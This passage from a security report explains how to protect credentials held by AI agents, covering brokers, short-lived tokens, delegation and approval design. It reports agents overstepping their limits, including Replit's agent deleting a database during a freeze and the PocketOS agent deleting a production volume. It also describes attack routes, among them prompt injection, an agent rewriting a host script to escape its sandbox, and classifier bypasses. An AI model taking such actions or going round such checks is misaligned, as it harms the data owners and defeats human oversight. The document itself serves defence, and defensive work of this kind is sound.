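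The gap is large in practice because connection strings and database passwords made up a substantial share of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian and Apiiro found. These credentials also give some of the most direct access to customer data.

A tool on the host is often the easier solution. Docker runs a gateway outside the sandbox that connects the agent to MCP servers, which can also run on the host. The owner gives the password to a server whose only tool applies migrations to one named test database. The agent calls that tool and receives the result, including any error message, but never the password. If the tool accepts any database command, planted text can make the agent use it to read or delete every table the password gives access to.

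A server on the host also runs outside the microVM, so if a flaw lets the agent run commands through it, those commands run on the developer's own machine. Owners who move a tool out of the sandbox to protect its password should therefore examine the tool's code more carefully than if it had stayed inside.

### Mistakes in the setup

The wrong setting in the FRED connector was harmless because it only stopped the key from working. Other mistakes expose keys. The maker of a Docker kit can turn off OAuth token masking, which lets the real token into the sandbox. After a request fails, a developer may also set the real key by hand inside the sandbox, which Docker advises against. The agent works after either change, so nobody has an immediate reason to notice it.

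The broker can become a way out of the sandbox. Docker can fetch a secret by running a command on the host, such as one that reads it from a password manager. If that command uses a script in the shared project folder, the agent can rewrite the script. The next time the broker fetches the secret, the agent's code runs on the host with the developer's privileges and can pass the secret on. Docker tells users to keep these scripts, and everything they load, outside any folder the sandbox can change.

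Kits from outside Docker can also request credentials. Docker requires the developer to approve each credential and each domain that may receive it, and saves the answers. When no one is present to answer, as in a CI/CD pipeline, the sandbox starts without the credential. This is the safer default, though a developer rushing to get a pipeline working could approve more domains than it needs.

Kenney and colleagues' two kinds of probe are a reasonable test for any broker. The owner sends one request that should succeed, then tries to find the key from inside the sandbox, including by sending the placeholder to a site that sends back what it receives. The test is quick and would expose most of the mistakes described here. An owner should run it with a key that opens nothing important and repeat it whenever the configuration changes.

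### One place that holds every key

A broker gathers keys that were previously scattered, so an attacker who breaks into it may get all of them at once. On 1 June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace them. As Kenney and colleagues point out, the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder copied or used every secret, but the users still had to treat their keys as exposed.

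The risk depends on where the broker runs. Docker's runs on the developer's computer and normally keeps keys in the operating system's password store. On a Linux server without such a store, it saves them in a file, and any program that can read the file can read the keys. Someone who broke into one developer's machine would get that developer's keys. A hosted service holds keys for many customers, which makes it a more valuable target but also justifies stronger protection. Anthropic encrypts each credential in its vault and requires a signed request to retrieve one.

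A broker that edits web requests can also read them and the responses. The routers that Liu and colleagues tested had the same access, and some abused the credentials they handled. A company should therefore choose a broker's operator as carefully as it chooses its production administrators.

Keeping secrets in one store is usually still an improvement. On the machines that GitGuardian studied, each working secret appeared in about eight places, and an attacker needed only one of them. A company can restrict and monitor one store much more easily than eight copies on every laptop. After a break-in, the store also provides a list of the keys to replace, which a company with scattered keys often lacks. The company still has to revoke each key with the service that issued it, because, as OpenAI warns, deleting a key from the vault doesn't revoke it.

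## How can credentials be made short-lived, narrow and tied to their holder?

A broker hides a key from the agent, but the key may still never expire and give access to every system the company runs. A company can limit the damage from theft or misuse by replacing the key with a credential that lasts for minutes, permits only what the task needs and works only for the program that requested it.

### How a running job proves what it is

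Programs usually identify themselves with a stored secret, but workload identity makes that secret unnecessary. A workload is a running program or job, and the platform that started it, such as a CI/CD service or a cloud provider, can already identify it. The platform can therefore sign a statement about the job that other services can check.

The usual format is an identity token under OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that adds proof of identity to OAuth. The token lists the platform that issued it (the issuer), the job it describes (the subject), the service it is meant for (the audience) and its expiry time. The platform signs it with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so a service can verify the signature without sharing a secret with the platform.

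Suppose a job on GitHub Actions needs to read data in Amazon's cloud. AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* documents the operation that makes this possible:

1. The job obtains an identity token from GitHub.
2. It sends the token to AWS's token service, along with the name of a role and the number of seconds it wants. It needs no AWS credential for this request.
3. The token service verifies the token and checks the role's trust policy, which lists the issuers whose tokens it accepts.
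4. The token service returns temporary credentials. These last an hour by default. A job can ask for as little as 15 minutes, and the role's owner can allow up to 12 hours.
5. The job signs its requests to Amazon's services with these credentials until they expire.

The pipeline no longer stores a permanent AWS key, so malware that searches it can steal only credentials that will soon expire. AWS's logs can also include the token's subject, so an investigator can see which job requested access.

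The caller can narrow the credentials further by attaching a session policy, a list of permissions for that session only. The credentials then permit only what both the role and the session policy allow. If the role can read 40 tables and the session policy allows reading one of them, the job can read only that one.

However, the session policy is optional, and the caller supplies it. If the request comes from the agent's environment, any code there can omit the policy and get all of the role's permissions. The company therefore has to make the request from outside that environment or create a role with narrow permissions.

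### Checking whose job it is

A valid signature shows that the platform issued the token, but the token may come from another customer's job on the same platform. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes this problem for Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels. The agent identifies itself to a company's systems with a signed token that lasts ten minutes, a feature now in public beta. All customers' tokens come from the same issuer, and all tokens meant for AWS have the same audience. Another company's token can therefore pass the checks on signature, issuer, audience and expiry.

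A token's subject contains the identifiers of the organisation and the agent, and is the only part that distinguishes one customer's token from another's. A company whose trust policy doesn't check the subject could let in another customer's agent. The omission is easy to miss because the company's own agent works normally without the check. Anthropic's console offers a test for this omission only to customers who connect through their own gateway, so those who connect an AWS role have to test for it themselves.

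Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation* recommends a similar check for identity providers that are open to the public. The customer writes a condition on the token's contents, and Google's token service rejects any token that fails it.

A rule can also be too broad within one company. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, which covers programs that call the Claude API, lets an administrator accept every subject with a given prefix. If that prefix covers all the jobs in a project, the test job with an agent in it can get the same access as the job that deploys to production.

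### Trading a token for a narrower one

A program that already has a token may need a narrower one for a single service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., 2020) defines a standard request for this, which Google Cloud's federation follows. The program sends its current token and can name the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs. The authorization server, which issues tokens, checks the request against its policy and returns a new token. If the new token's scope differs from the scope requested, the server must state the actual scope.

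In the standard's example, a website's front-end server trades a user's token for one that works at a backend service for 60 seconds, so a thief who copies the new token has at most a minute to use it.

A token request that names several services and several scopes is a request for every scope on every service. Suppose an agent needs to read the production database and write to the test database. If one request names both databases and both permissions, it also includes write access to production. The agent should have a separate token for each database.

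Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one doesn't normally cancel the broad one, so a thief can still take it if it is in the agent's environment. Jones and colleagues also warn that a server may choose not to authenticate the program requesting the exchange, which lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for others.

### One table for twelve minutes

Suppose the migration failed because of a few malformed orders in production, and the agent needs to read the orders table for 12 minutes to find them. The database has 40 tables, and the company can grant access to each one separately. A service outside the sandbox requests credentials for a read-only role and attaches a session policy that limits them to the orders table. AWS issues these credentials for at least 15 minutes, so they stay valid for at least three minutes after the task ends.

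The table compares this token with an administrator's key that never expires, assuming, as in the earlier example, that the key is revoked 21 days after it is stolen.

| | Permanent administrator key | Fifteen-minute read-only token |
|---|---|---|
| Time a stolen copy works | 21 days | At most 15 minutes, even if nobody notices |
| Operations | Read, change and delete data, and create more keys | Read |
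| Data exposed | All 40 tables | The orders table |

The token shortens the time a thief has to use a stolen credential by a factor of about 2,000. The limit on operations also prevents the company's own agent from deleting the table if it mistakes production for a test copy.

The token still exposes every order in the table, and 15 minutes is a long time for an attacker as fast as the agent that raided Key Vault. The company could reduce the loss further by giving its agent a copy of only the malformed orders.

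Expiry helps more when losses grow steadily over time. At the METR theft's average rate of about $1,200 an hour, fifteen minutes of use would have cost about $300. However, a thief who knew the key would soon expire could have spent faster. METR's attacker could also have asked the agent for a new key as long as the dashboard stayed open.

A connection opened with a short-lived credential can stay open after the credential expires. Many databases check a login only when a program connects, so a thief who connects just before the credential expires may be able to keep reading data until the database closes the connection.

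### Tokens that work only for their holder

A bearer token works for anyone who copies it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a way to tie a token to a private key, so that a program using the token must prove it has the key.

The program first generates a key pair. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a proof signed with the private key, and the authorization server links the new token to that public key. For each later request, the program signs a new proof that contains:

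- the request's method and address;
- the time and a unique identifier;
- a hash of the token, which is a fingerprint computed from its text.

The service receiving the request checks that the proof matches the request and the token, and that the key that signed the proof is the one linked to the token.

Requiring a signed proof with each use of a token makes many of the leaks in agents' environments harmless. If a script prints the token and the harness adds it to the context, the model's provider and anyone who later reads the transcript have the token but can't sign a proof. A thief who also copies a proof can reuse it only for the same method and address, and only for the seconds or minutes that the service accepts it. A service that records each proof's identifier can reject any reuse.

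*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) achieves a similar result with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Usually only the server presents a certificate. Under mutual TLS, the program also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key. The authorization server links the token to that certificate, and the service must reject the token if it arrives over a connection that uses a different certificate.

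With mutual TLS, the service has to request the certificate while the connection is opening, before it receives any token, so its operator has to decide in advance which addresses require certificates. DPoP avoids this by putting the proof in an ordinary request header. Both methods work only if the service supports them, so a company can't add them on its own to a service that accepts bearer tokens.

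### When the private key is stored beside the token

If the private key is in a file next to the token, malware can copy both and sign valid proofs from anywhere. AWS's temporary credentials have this weakness. They consist of an identifier, a session token and a secret key that the program uses to sign its requests. The session token is useless by itself, but the program receives all three parts in one response and usually stores them together, so a thief who finds one will probably find the others.

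A security chip or a separate program can hold the private key and sign proofs without releasing it, as an SSH agent does. But Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP's protection is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code in the environment of the program that requests the proofs. The attacker's code can request new proofs as long as that program is online, and the attacker can use them there or on another machine.

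The code can also prepare proofs with future timestamps and send them out for later use. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on an office computer and uses them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose.

None of this stops an attacker from misusing the agent through prompt injection, because the agent is the credential's legitimate holder. The proof also covers only the method and address of a request, so a proof for posting a comment is valid whether the comment reports a bug or contains customers' records.

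The private key is therefore best kept outside the sandbox, like any other secret. In Claude Tag, a proxy attaches the credential or signs the request, so neither the model nor its sandbox ever has the credential.

### The renewal problem

An agent often works longer than its token lasts, so the software around it renews the token automatically. Anthropic's programming libraries, for example, read an identity token from a file that the platform keeps up to date, exchange it for an API token, and repeat this shortly before the API token expires. Other code that can read the file can also exchange the identity token for an API token.

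In Google's cloud, there may be no file to protect. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud*, any computing environment that can reach the metadata service can request a signed identity token for its attached service account. The ability to request tokens is itself a standing credential, as it is with the metadata service's temporary credentials, and it doesn't appear in any list of keys.

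Suppose an intruder can run code in the environment for a time R, and each token lasts for a time L. The intruder can renew the token until the company shuts them out, and the last token then works for up to L longer, so their total access lasts for up to

R + L

Short-lived tokens protect well against leaked text. If tokens last an hour, a thief who copied one and can't get back into the environment can use it only until it expires, at most an hour later. Expiry does almost nothing to limit theft by hostile code in the environment, because an intruder who stays for 21 days can keep copying new tokens.

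A short-lived credential can sometimes be used to obtain others. AWS lets a program use one role's temporary credentials to request credentials for another role, if the second role's trust policy permits it. To work out what a credential exposes, its owner has to include every role that its holder could move to.

Some measures make renewal harder for a thief. By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token with a unique identifier only once, so a thief can't use a copy of one that the job has already exchanged. This doesn't stop code that can request a fresh token. A company can move renewal to a service outside the sandbox that stops issuing tokens when the task ends. It can also give each task a new machine and destroy it afterwards, so an intruder loses everything on it, including the ability to renew.

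### Expiry, revocation and outages

Tokens and credentials can remain valid after a company withdraws access, which matters if somebody has copied them. When a company removes an AWS connection from Claude Tag, the agent stops using it within about a minute. An identity token that Anthropic has already issued stays valid for ten minutes from when it was issued, and AWS credentials already obtained with such a token last their full hour.

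An administrator can cut off access sooner by removing the role's permissions, which AWS checks on every request, but this also stops every other program that uses the role. For token exchange, Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether revoking the original token also cancels the tokens obtained with it.

Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay, and services differ in how short they allow. An administrator can set tokens for the Claude API to last anywhere from 60 seconds to 24 hours. The default is an hour, but Anthropic's set-up wizard suggests ten minutes. The identity token imposes another limit. If T is the lifetime the administrator has set and r is the time left on the identity token, both in seconds, the new token lasts for

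L = max(60, min(T, 2r))

If T is one hour and the identity token has four minutes left, the API token lasts eight minutes. This keeps the API token from remaining valid long after the identity token expires.

Very short lifetimes make agents depend on the token service. Anthropic's libraries first try to renew a token two minutes before it expires and report an error if they have no replacement 30 seconds before expiry, so they can tolerate an outage of about 90 seconds. If a company's identity provider fails for half an hour, all its agents with ten-minute tokens lose access, while an agent with a permanent key keeps working. A company whose agents repair outages has to consider that its identity provider may be among the systems that fail.

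### Permanent keys that remain

Many services still issue only permanent keys. A company that uses one of these services can put the key in a broker, restrict the requests that the broker permits and replace the key regularly. Even Google Cloud says that, while most of its interfaces support federated identities, some have limitations.

A static API key can also remain in use after a company sets up federation. Anthropic's libraries check the environment for a static key before they try federation, so if an administrator leaves the old key in an environment variable, the program keeps using it. Because this produces no error, the company may wrongly believe it has moved to short-lived tokens.

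Anthropic tells customers to remove the old variable everywhere, confirm which credential the program now uses, and then delete the key. Deleting the key also disables any forgotten copies.

Federation also moves some of the risk to the identity provider. An attacker who can make the provider sign false identity tokens can get a credential for any job the rules accept.

### Scope for a task nobody has planned

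The agent with the read-only token may find that the malformed orders all refer to missing customers. It then needs to read the customer table, which its token doesn't cover. If the company had included that table from the start, the token would have exposed customers' personal details during every similar task, even those that didn't need them.

The agent can instead request a second token when it needs one. A policy could automatically grant read access to a table of product names but refer a request for customer records to a person. This works best if the agent states which table it needs and why. However, planted text may have manipulated the model that gives the reason, so the policy should depend mainly on what the token would permit.

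Session policies can only remove permissions from a role, so if the agent may need the customer table later, the role must already include access to it. Each narrow token may therefore come from a broad role that is available to any program that can request it. A company can avoid this by creating many narrow roles, but then someone has to maintain them and decide which one each task gets.

The service's permission system also limits how narrow a credential can be. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service, so a company can't request a narrower scope than the service offers. Even if Railway's project tokens had expired after 15 minutes, an agent could still have used one to delete a volume in that time.

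### Separate identities for agents

An agent that uses an employee's token appears in the logs as the employee. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation and distinguish it from delegation, where the token identifies both parties. A delegated token can name the employee as its subject and the agent in a separate field, called "act" for actor. The service can then let an employee delete a table but refuse the same request from the employee's agent.

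If one agent hands work to another, the token can list the earlier actors as well as the current one. Services may use the list of earlier actors only as a record, and must base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor. A service therefore can't refuse a request because it distrusts the first agent, so the authorization server has to consider that agent when it decides whether to issue the token.

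According to McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, existing specifications don't describe actors consistently across the common kinds of token. They also have no standard way to classify an actor, for example as an AI agent, or to signal whether a server supports delegation. McGuinness proposes common rules in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Individuals can submit such drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and this version expired on 29 October 2026.

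In *Anthropic Just Killed the API Key*, Molleti reports that engineers from companies including AWS and Zscaler have proposed a broader IETF draft on agent identity, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. Molleti also warns that workload identity identifies the program making a request but not the user it is acting for, and expects this to lead to confused-deputy flaws.

In a Slack channel, Claude Tag acts under its own identity, and the subject of its token identifies the agent and the organisation but no employee. The company attaches each connection to particular channels. An employee who isn't allowed to open a database could therefore get its contents by asking the agent in a channel where the agent has access, unless the company limits who can join that channel or checks the person in some other way.

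### One credential for many agents

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which was still in public preview in May 2026, gives agents their own kind of account in Entra, the company's directory service. Each agent's account has its own permissions and is created from a template called a blueprint. Graeber explains in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* that only the blueprint, not the individual agents, logs in with a credential, and that anyone who can log in as the blueprint can act as any of its agents.

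Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) demonstrates a scenario in which an attacker has taken over an account that manages agents at a parent company. The attacker adds a credential to a blueprint there and uses it to act as an agent in a subsidiary's separate directory. That agent helps locked-out employees, so it can issue temporary passes that replace a user's password and second login step. With one of these passes, the attacker gains full control of the subsidiary's directory.

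Datadog staged this attack and reports no victims. It notes that ordinary applications in Microsoft's cloud carry the same risk, although one blueprint can control more identities with more varied permissions. The demonstration also illustrates the renewal problem, because each token lasted about an hour but the secret that the attacker added to the blueprint could obtain new ones at any time for almost 15 months.

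An agent can add such a secret itself if it has the wrong permission. In May 2026, Graeber set up and investigated a case in which an agent created from a development blueprint added a secret to a production blueprint. The audit log recorded the change but labelled the agent "notAgentic" and left out its blueprint and network address. He had to match the entry to other logs by time and identifier to establish that an agent was responsible. Microsoft may have improved the logs since then, but a separate identity is of limited use to investigators if the main record of a change doesn't show it.

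Companies can at least watch for permanent secrets in these systems. Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* describes an alert for when an agent hosted in Microsoft's cloud logs in with a stored secret. These agents should use certificates or federated credentials, so such a login means that either somebody has misconfigured the agent or an intruder has added a way in.

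## When should an agent reach production, and who approves it?

Even a credential that lasts only 15 minutes lets an agent change production during that time, so somebody has to decide which tasks justify issuing one. A company can decide once, when it sets up the agent, or separately for each task. Deciding per task suits agents better because their work varies. The same agent may rename a column in a test database and later correct customers' orders, and only the second task needs production.

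### Four ways to arrange access

For most coding work, a test copy of the system with no live keys is enough. The agent can run the migration, wreck the database and start again. A thief has no production key to steal there, and a mistake can't reach customers. This protection depends on keeping every live key out of the agent's reach. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but it could read a file containing a token for the whole account. The test copy should also contain invented records, because a thief can use a copy of real customers' data as easily as the original.

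A test copy doesn't reproduce every fault. In the earlier example, the malformed orders that stopped the migration existed only in production. The agent can look for them in a read replica, a second database that continuously receives the main one's changes and accepts only queries. The agent can't alter or delete an order there, and a slow query doesn't hold up customers' purchases. It can still read whatever its login permits, so planted text could make it leak the orders if it can also send data out. In PostgreSQL's standard form of replication, the replica copies the user accounts too, so the agent could use the same login to change the main database unless a network rule blocks it or the login has only read permission.

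Once the agent has found the bad orders, it can write a script to correct them and submit the script as a pull request. A person reviews it, and a separate pipeline with its own credential runs it. The agent never gets write access to production, so it can't make a change there that nobody has read. This works only if the agent can't approve its own request, edit the pipeline's settings or change the script after the review. The pipeline should run exactly the commit that the reviewer saw.

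Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, uses this arrangement for its own staff's agents. The agents reach internal systems through 27 MCP servers, all of which began as read-only. When employees asked for tools that could make changes, the company put a shared control layer, WriteGuard, in front of the servers. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe how the layer handles GitLab, where Cloudflare keeps code. An agent may read, comment on or create proposed changes, but WriteGuard blocks and records any attempt to merge one into the main code, because merging usually starts a deployment.

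Some repairs can't be scripted in advance because each step depends on the result of the one before. For these, a person can grant the agent temporary elevation, such as a role that can edit the orders table and lapses after 20 minutes. Neither the agent nor a thief can use the access outside that period, but during it the agent can do anything the role permits, any number of times. The person is therefore approving a range of actions and needs to choose a narrow role. Fisher and Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write in *Back to the Future* that such just-in-time access is not yet in operation everywhere.

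### Why the check has to run outside the model

Telling an agent to ask before changing production works only while the model follows the instruction. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database during a declared freeze. An approval prompt from the harness is more reliable because ordinary code displays it regardless of what the model generates. But Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that Cloudflare decided not to rely on these prompts because they behave differently across harnesses and users can turn them off.

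Users often loosen permission checks or turn them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

The check is harder to avoid if it runs in the component that holds the credential. The agent then has no working key until its request has passed. Cloudflare built Agent Lee, an assistant for its customers, on this principle. In April 2026 it gained the ability to change customers' settings, such as the DNS records that direct visitors to a website, according to Cloudflare's *Agent Lee adds Write Operations and Generative UI* (2026). Czajkowski, Somaiah and Wilmoth, in *Introducing Agent Lee*, explain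 how it handles a request:

1. The model writes a short program that calls Cloudflare's API. The program contains no key.
2. The program goes to a proxy, which inspects the method and content of the call and classes it as a read or a write.
3. The proxy passes reads straight on.
4. It holds writes until the user approves them in the dashboard.
5. It adds the API key and forwards the call.

Even if planted text takes over the model, it can't skip the fourth step, because the model has no key to make the change itself. This is Cloudflare's own description, and no independent test seems to be public. Agent Lee had about 18,000 daily users and made nearly 250,000 tool calls a day when the post appeared, so the design works at scale. Czajkowski and colleagues don't report how many of those calls were writes or how often users refused one, so it's unclear whether the approvals catch mistakes.

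The proxy also has to recognise a write. sysdesign-wiki's *Credentialed proxy sandbox*, an engineering reference that draws on such company posts, warns that this fails when a request has effects the proxy can't see. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a stored function that deletes rows. Cloudflare can know what each call does because it controls the API behind Agent Lee, but a broker in front of another company's service has less information and should hold any request it can't classify. Similarly, once the owner has written a policy for a credential, a broker described in human.tech's *Policies & Approval* requires approval for any method the policy doesn't list.

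An outside check is useless if the agent can bypass it. If an employee's GitLab token is in a file on the laptop, an agent there could use it to merge code without going through WriteGuard. The check also has to run for every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up.

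### What the approver needs to see

An approver who sees only "Clean up after failed migration: allow?" might reasonably click yes. The same person will probably refuse if the screen shows that the request will delete the storage volume holding the production database, along with its backups, and that neither can be restored.

The second message states the exact operation, its target and whether it can be undone. The approval system has to get these facts from the service that will carry out the request, because the model's own description may repeat the mistake that the approver is supposed to catch. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook a production volume for a staging one, so its summary would have named the wrong environment. Showing the raw command isn't enough either, because a volume's identifier is a string of letters and digits that few people would recognise. The system should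 look the identifier up and display "production", the volume's name and its size. For a database change, it can first count the rows the query would affect without changing them, so that an approver who expected to correct six orders will notice if the count is 60,000.

An approval should cover only the exact request the approver saw. If the agent changes the command or its target afterwards, the new version needs its own approval. An unused approval should expire within minutes, since the state of production may have changed.

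The person who gave the agent the task can answer approval requests fastest, but wants the task finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. For systems that other people depend on, someone else should be the approver. The Financial Times reported that Kiro's change at AWS went ahead without a second person's approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions to hold for approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records.

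The agencies also describe a company whose update agent has permission to write anywhere on its computers. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, although the insider isn't entitled to delete them. A reviewer whose approval screen showed only the patch would not have seen the log deletion. The agencies recommend holding every request to delete logs until a person has approved it, and keeping agents in environments from which they can't write to the logs.

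Approval screens create their own risk because people get used to answering an agent's questions. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent can use the same kind of prompt to ask for a password. The hosting company Cloud 66 says in *Approving sensitive MCP actions* that it avoids this by having users type cloud keys into a separate browser form, which sends the keys directly to the company. It also tells users to stop if an agent asks for keys in the conversation.

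### Asking too often and too rarely

Anthropic first reported that people approved 93% of its coding agent's requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concluded from this figure that a human approver no longer works as a safety control. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, though it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands were approved.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because each tester received one dangerous command among routine ones. Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

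The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers had stopped only six of those. Running the classifier and also asking a tester about every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting someone for each command. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in a mock project, so engineers guarding their own production database might do better. Anthropic also published these results to justify making auto mode the default. But the fall from 17% to 5% happened under the same artificial conditions, and it supports the common explanation of approval fatigue, that people stop reading prompts when there are too many.

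People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of the plans, which suggests that they read them. The figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another design. Fisher and Galluzzo mention a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance. The approval is worth little unless software then restricts the agent to the plan, because the agent may hit an error partway through and try something the plan didn't contain.

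Suppose a team's agents make 300 requests a day, three of which would change production. If a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each request, the reviews take 100 minutes, and by the afternoon the person is probably approving requests without reading them. If the system requires approval only for the three production changes, the person can spend five minutes on each, or 15 minutes in total. But the team then depends on its list of risky actions being complete. If the list omits clearing the cache, an agent could clear it without approval and overload the database.

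Frequent prompts also push people to skip checks. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were bypassing permission checks entirely. A classifier can reasonably replace the prompts for ordinary commands, but it is also a model and can misjudge them. After the AI safety start-up Apollo Research attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier still missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes.

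### Deletions that wait and backups out of reach

Since approvers will miss some mistakes, the company should also make mistakes reversible. With delayed deletion, the service hides deleted data but erases it only after a set period. Railway now waits 48 hours before it erases a volume. The agent's credential may request a deletion, but it must not be able to shorten the waiting period or erase the data before it ends. Otherwise, an agent trying to free disk space could delete data and then permanently erase it with the next command.

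During the delay, the company pays for storage it no longer wants, and an agent clearing a full disk to end an outage frees no space. Personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase also remains until the delay ends, so the company needs a separate procedure for such requests.

Delayed deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites data, for example by running a faulty script that sets every price to zero. A replica doesn't help either, because it copies the zeros within seconds. The company needs backups that keep earlier versions, stored in an account that none of the agent's credentials can open. PocketOS's ordinary backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. The backup system can fetch data from production with its own read-only login, so that production doesn't need a key to the backups. Many storage services can also lock a backup for a fixed time, during which even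 an administrator can't delete it.

Backups limit the loss to whatever changed since the last one. If the company backs up at 2 a.m. and the agent destroys the database at 5 p.m., 15 hours of orders are gone, unless the database also keeps a continuous record of changes. Someone also has to practise restoring, because otherwise the company can't know how long it takes. Backups can't undo the leak of a customer list or an email that an agent sent to every customer, so for those actions the company can rely only on checks made beforehand.

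### The case for standing access

Waiting for approval can prolong an outage. Czajkowski and colleagues open their account of Agent Lee with a program that starts failing at 2 a.m., when most developers have no expert colleague to help. Agent Lee can find the cause and repair it, but somebody has to be awake to approve the repair. An agent with standing access could restart the service without waiting for anyone.

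The value of waiting for a person depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the agent's repair is harmful, c the chance that the approver stops a harmful one, H the loss if it goes through, and D the cost of the delay. On average, asking is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

Suppose an outage costs a shop $200 a minute and waking an engineer adds 14 minutes, so D is $2,800. A wrongly deleted database would cost $500,000. If the engineer catches every harmful repair, asking saves money on average when more than one repair in about 180 is harmful. If the engineer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catches only 13.6% of harmful repairs (c), the threshold rises to about one in 24. The case for standing access is therefore strongest where approvers are careless, as they probably often are at 3 a.m.

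Approvals also hold up work during the day. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that with the default prompts, a user can't start a large task and walk away. It also reports that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, although the people who adopted it may already have been more productive. Static credentials are also simpler to run. Cloudflare says giving agents their own accounts with static credentials is one of the biggest mistakes it sees, but accepts this for simple uses and quick prototypes.

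The approval system can itself fail, perhaps in the same outage that the agent is trying to repair. It then has to either block everything or let everything through. Cloud 66 chooses to block, so tools that need approval fail immediately if the user's software can't display an approval prompt. Blocking is safer. When the login check on METR's dashboard stopped working, it let strangers in. But blocking may also prevent an agent from making a fix that it knows would end the outage.

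Much of this case concerns a few familiar repairs that a company can approve in advance, such as restarting a named service, returning to the previous version or adding at most five servers. Each repair becomes a tool that performs only that operation and keeps the credential on its side. The agent can only choose from a fixed list of services. In the shop's case, an unnecessary restart might cost $5,000 at most. With H that low, waiting for even a perfect approver is worthwhile only if more than 56% of the restarts are harmful, so the agent might as well go ahead without waiting.

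This also weakens prompt injection. Meta's Rule of Two would require human supervision of an agent that reads customers' text and changes production, but planted text can't make a restart tool delete a table. It could still make the agent restart the service every minute, so the tool needs a rate limit. The permission also has to be specific. human.tech's broker can let an agent run unattended by approving whole methods in advance, but the method that restarts a server in one company's API may delete a customer in another's.

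Agents can do some overnight work without access to production. Anthropic describes agents at the self-driving company Nuro that run research experiments overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning.

For a fault that nobody foresaw, a person can use emergency access, often called break-glass access. The company keeps a powerful credential in a store that doesn't depend on the normal approval system. Opening the store alerts several people and starts a log that the credential's user can't edit. The credential expires after an hour or so, and the company replaces it after each use. The engineer on duty can use the credential directly or to grant the agent a narrow role for a few minutes. This still requires waking somebody, which is reasonable for a rare fault with unknown consequences. Colleagues should review every use the next day. If staff open the store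 every week, the normal approvals are probably too slow.

### What official guidance recommends, and what is binding

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, has published a list of the top ten risks for agents. According to quotations collected by the identity company Descope, OWASP recommends short-lived, narrow tokens for each task and human approval for actions that change an agent's goal. The security company Aikido says OWASP's measures also include checking authorisation on every action.

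The six agencies, which include the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They ask companies to use credentials that expire when the job is complete and to revoke extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. They are stricter than OWASP about which work to give agents, and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude most changes to production. But the agencies also explain in the same document how to approve high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

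NIST has so far mostly asked questions. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie a person's approval to the agent's identity. In a later post that draws on the replies, Fisher and Galluzzo support narrow, short-lived credentials but warn against relying too heavily on human approval. The agencies recommend many approval points but say much less about approval fatigue.

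All three therefore favour narrow permissions, credentials that expire and some human approval, though they differ on how much approval can achieve. None of this guidance is binding in itself. OWASP has no power to enforce its list, and the agencies describe their document as general material that isn't legal advice. But a company can bind itself by promising a customer that it will follow one of these documents, and existing law still applies. European data protection law, for example, requires appropriate security for personal data whether an employee or an agent handles it.

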